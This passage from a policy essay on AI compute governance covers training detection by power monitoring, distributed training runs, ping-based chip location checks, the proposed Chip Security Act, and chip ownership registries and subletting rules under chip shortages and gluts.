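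Tenant turnover is a particular problem for Kimpson's method, which needs a recording of the tenant's permitted work before monitoring begins. A faulty recording can make the probe miss training without any warning. When the researchers left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the probe flagged all work of that kind. A new tenant with different software would therefore probably need a new recording, which is reasonable to ask of a lab staying for five years but hardly of a customer renting a cluster for a weekend.

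The difference between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may come to look more alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its training time producing answers, which is the same work it does for customers. A regulator could still measure total compute, but might not be able to tell how much of it was used for training.

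### Training across several sites

An inspector who looks only for one enormous cluster could miss a training run that uses several smaller ones. The largest companies already connect their sites, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres. Such a run is not especially hard to find, because one well-known company owns the data centres and the network between them.

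Public training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The model processed a trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 8,000 times larger. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model also trained over the internet, has 72 billion parameters and processed about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its total was nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still about a thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate and a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

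INTELLECT-1's chips spent surprisingly little time waiting for data. They were computing 96% of the time when all of them were in the United States and 83% when they were spread around the world. The model may also learn less from each step because distant sites exchange results only occasionally. A lack of chips probably limited the size of these runs more than slow connections did, and a glut would make chips easier to gather.

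Dividing a run in this way hides its size better than its type. The chips at each site still work in step, so a local power meter should still detect the rhythmic power use of training, but measurements at one site don't reveal the run's total size.

### Checking where a chip is

A government can also check a chip's location remotely. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and would require a round trip of about 20 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since network congestion can delay a reply from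 a chip that is where it should be.

According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, software alone is enough for such checks, which should be fairly cheap. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways to verify a chip's location. Their co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only ping-based checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Methods such as satellite positioning and inventory software were not secure enough. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still want inspections as a supplement, because someone has to follow up when a chip seems to be in the wrong place.

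The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would require checks on advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July lawmakers planned to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expects the final text of the defence bill in December. R Street Institute, in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), objects that using the defence bill cuts short the debate on a new kind of control.

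The draft leaves the choice of method open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and ping signals as the options. An attestation is only a company's word, so the law could rely on a weaker method than the two the Georgetown researchers accepted. Rehman notes that the draft calls the inspections "periodic", and that an owner who knows the date can move chips in advance. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

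The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Nothing in writing backs his account, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's public product, Fleet Intelligence, is more modest. Announced in December 2025, it lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Smugglers have no reason to install it, so it is useful only for honest owners.

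Even a perfect location check would not identify the chip's user. Tech Policy Press notes that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. American rules have treated those two uses very differently since November 2026. The bill's sponsor seems to have noticed this gap. An amendment by Huizenga (2026) would have officials look for ways to verify whether anyone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, and "accessed" could cover remote use.

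Location checks should work about equally well whether chips have many owners or few, because a chip responds regardless of who owns it. But a chip can't respond while it is boxed up. In a shortage, almost every owner wants to use every chip, so a failure to respond is suspicious. In a glut, thousands of unresponsive chips might simply be unsold, and inspectors would have to open warehouses to find out.

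### Measures that suit both markets

In a shortage, the regulator's main problem is that it depends on the few companies it monitors. They own the data centers, run the meters and train the models, and a government that needs their chips may hesitate to press them. Meters owned by the inspector and rules covering the companies' internal use would help most in this case. In a glut, the regulator can ask more companies, but each knows less and its answers go out of date sooner.

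Records that follow each chip from owner to owner would be useful in both a glut and a shortage. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry. Each entry could list a chip's serial number, owner and address, and the seller could remain responsible until the buyer had registered, much as with a car. A liquidator would then have to name the new owner to complete a sale. The draft Chip Security Act would cover exports and transfers within a foreign country, such as a resale in Malaysia, but not resales within the United States.

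A chip registry records who owns a chip, not who rents it, so subtenants need a separate rule. European data-protection law has a similar rule for subcontractors. A company that processes personal data for another may not subcontract the work without permission. It must put the same duties into the subcontractor's contract, and it stays liable if the subcontractor fails to meet them. A compute rule could likewise require a lab that sublets 1,000 GPUs to report the subtenant to its provider, impose the same checks on the subtenant, and count the subtenant's chip-hours towards its own total unless it had reported them.

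Some labs would sublet secretly anyway. The building's operator couldn't identify the subtenant, but its records might show a change, such as training on a cluster that the lab had declared for inference, or heavy traffic to unfamiliar addresses. The operator, or a regulator that received the same data, could then ask the lab for an explanation.

Both measures would be easier to introduce during a shortage. When buyers are competing for chips, suppliers can make registration a condition of delivery, and most new chips still go from the factory to a small number of known companies. A registry started during a glut would first have to trace chips that had already changed hands.
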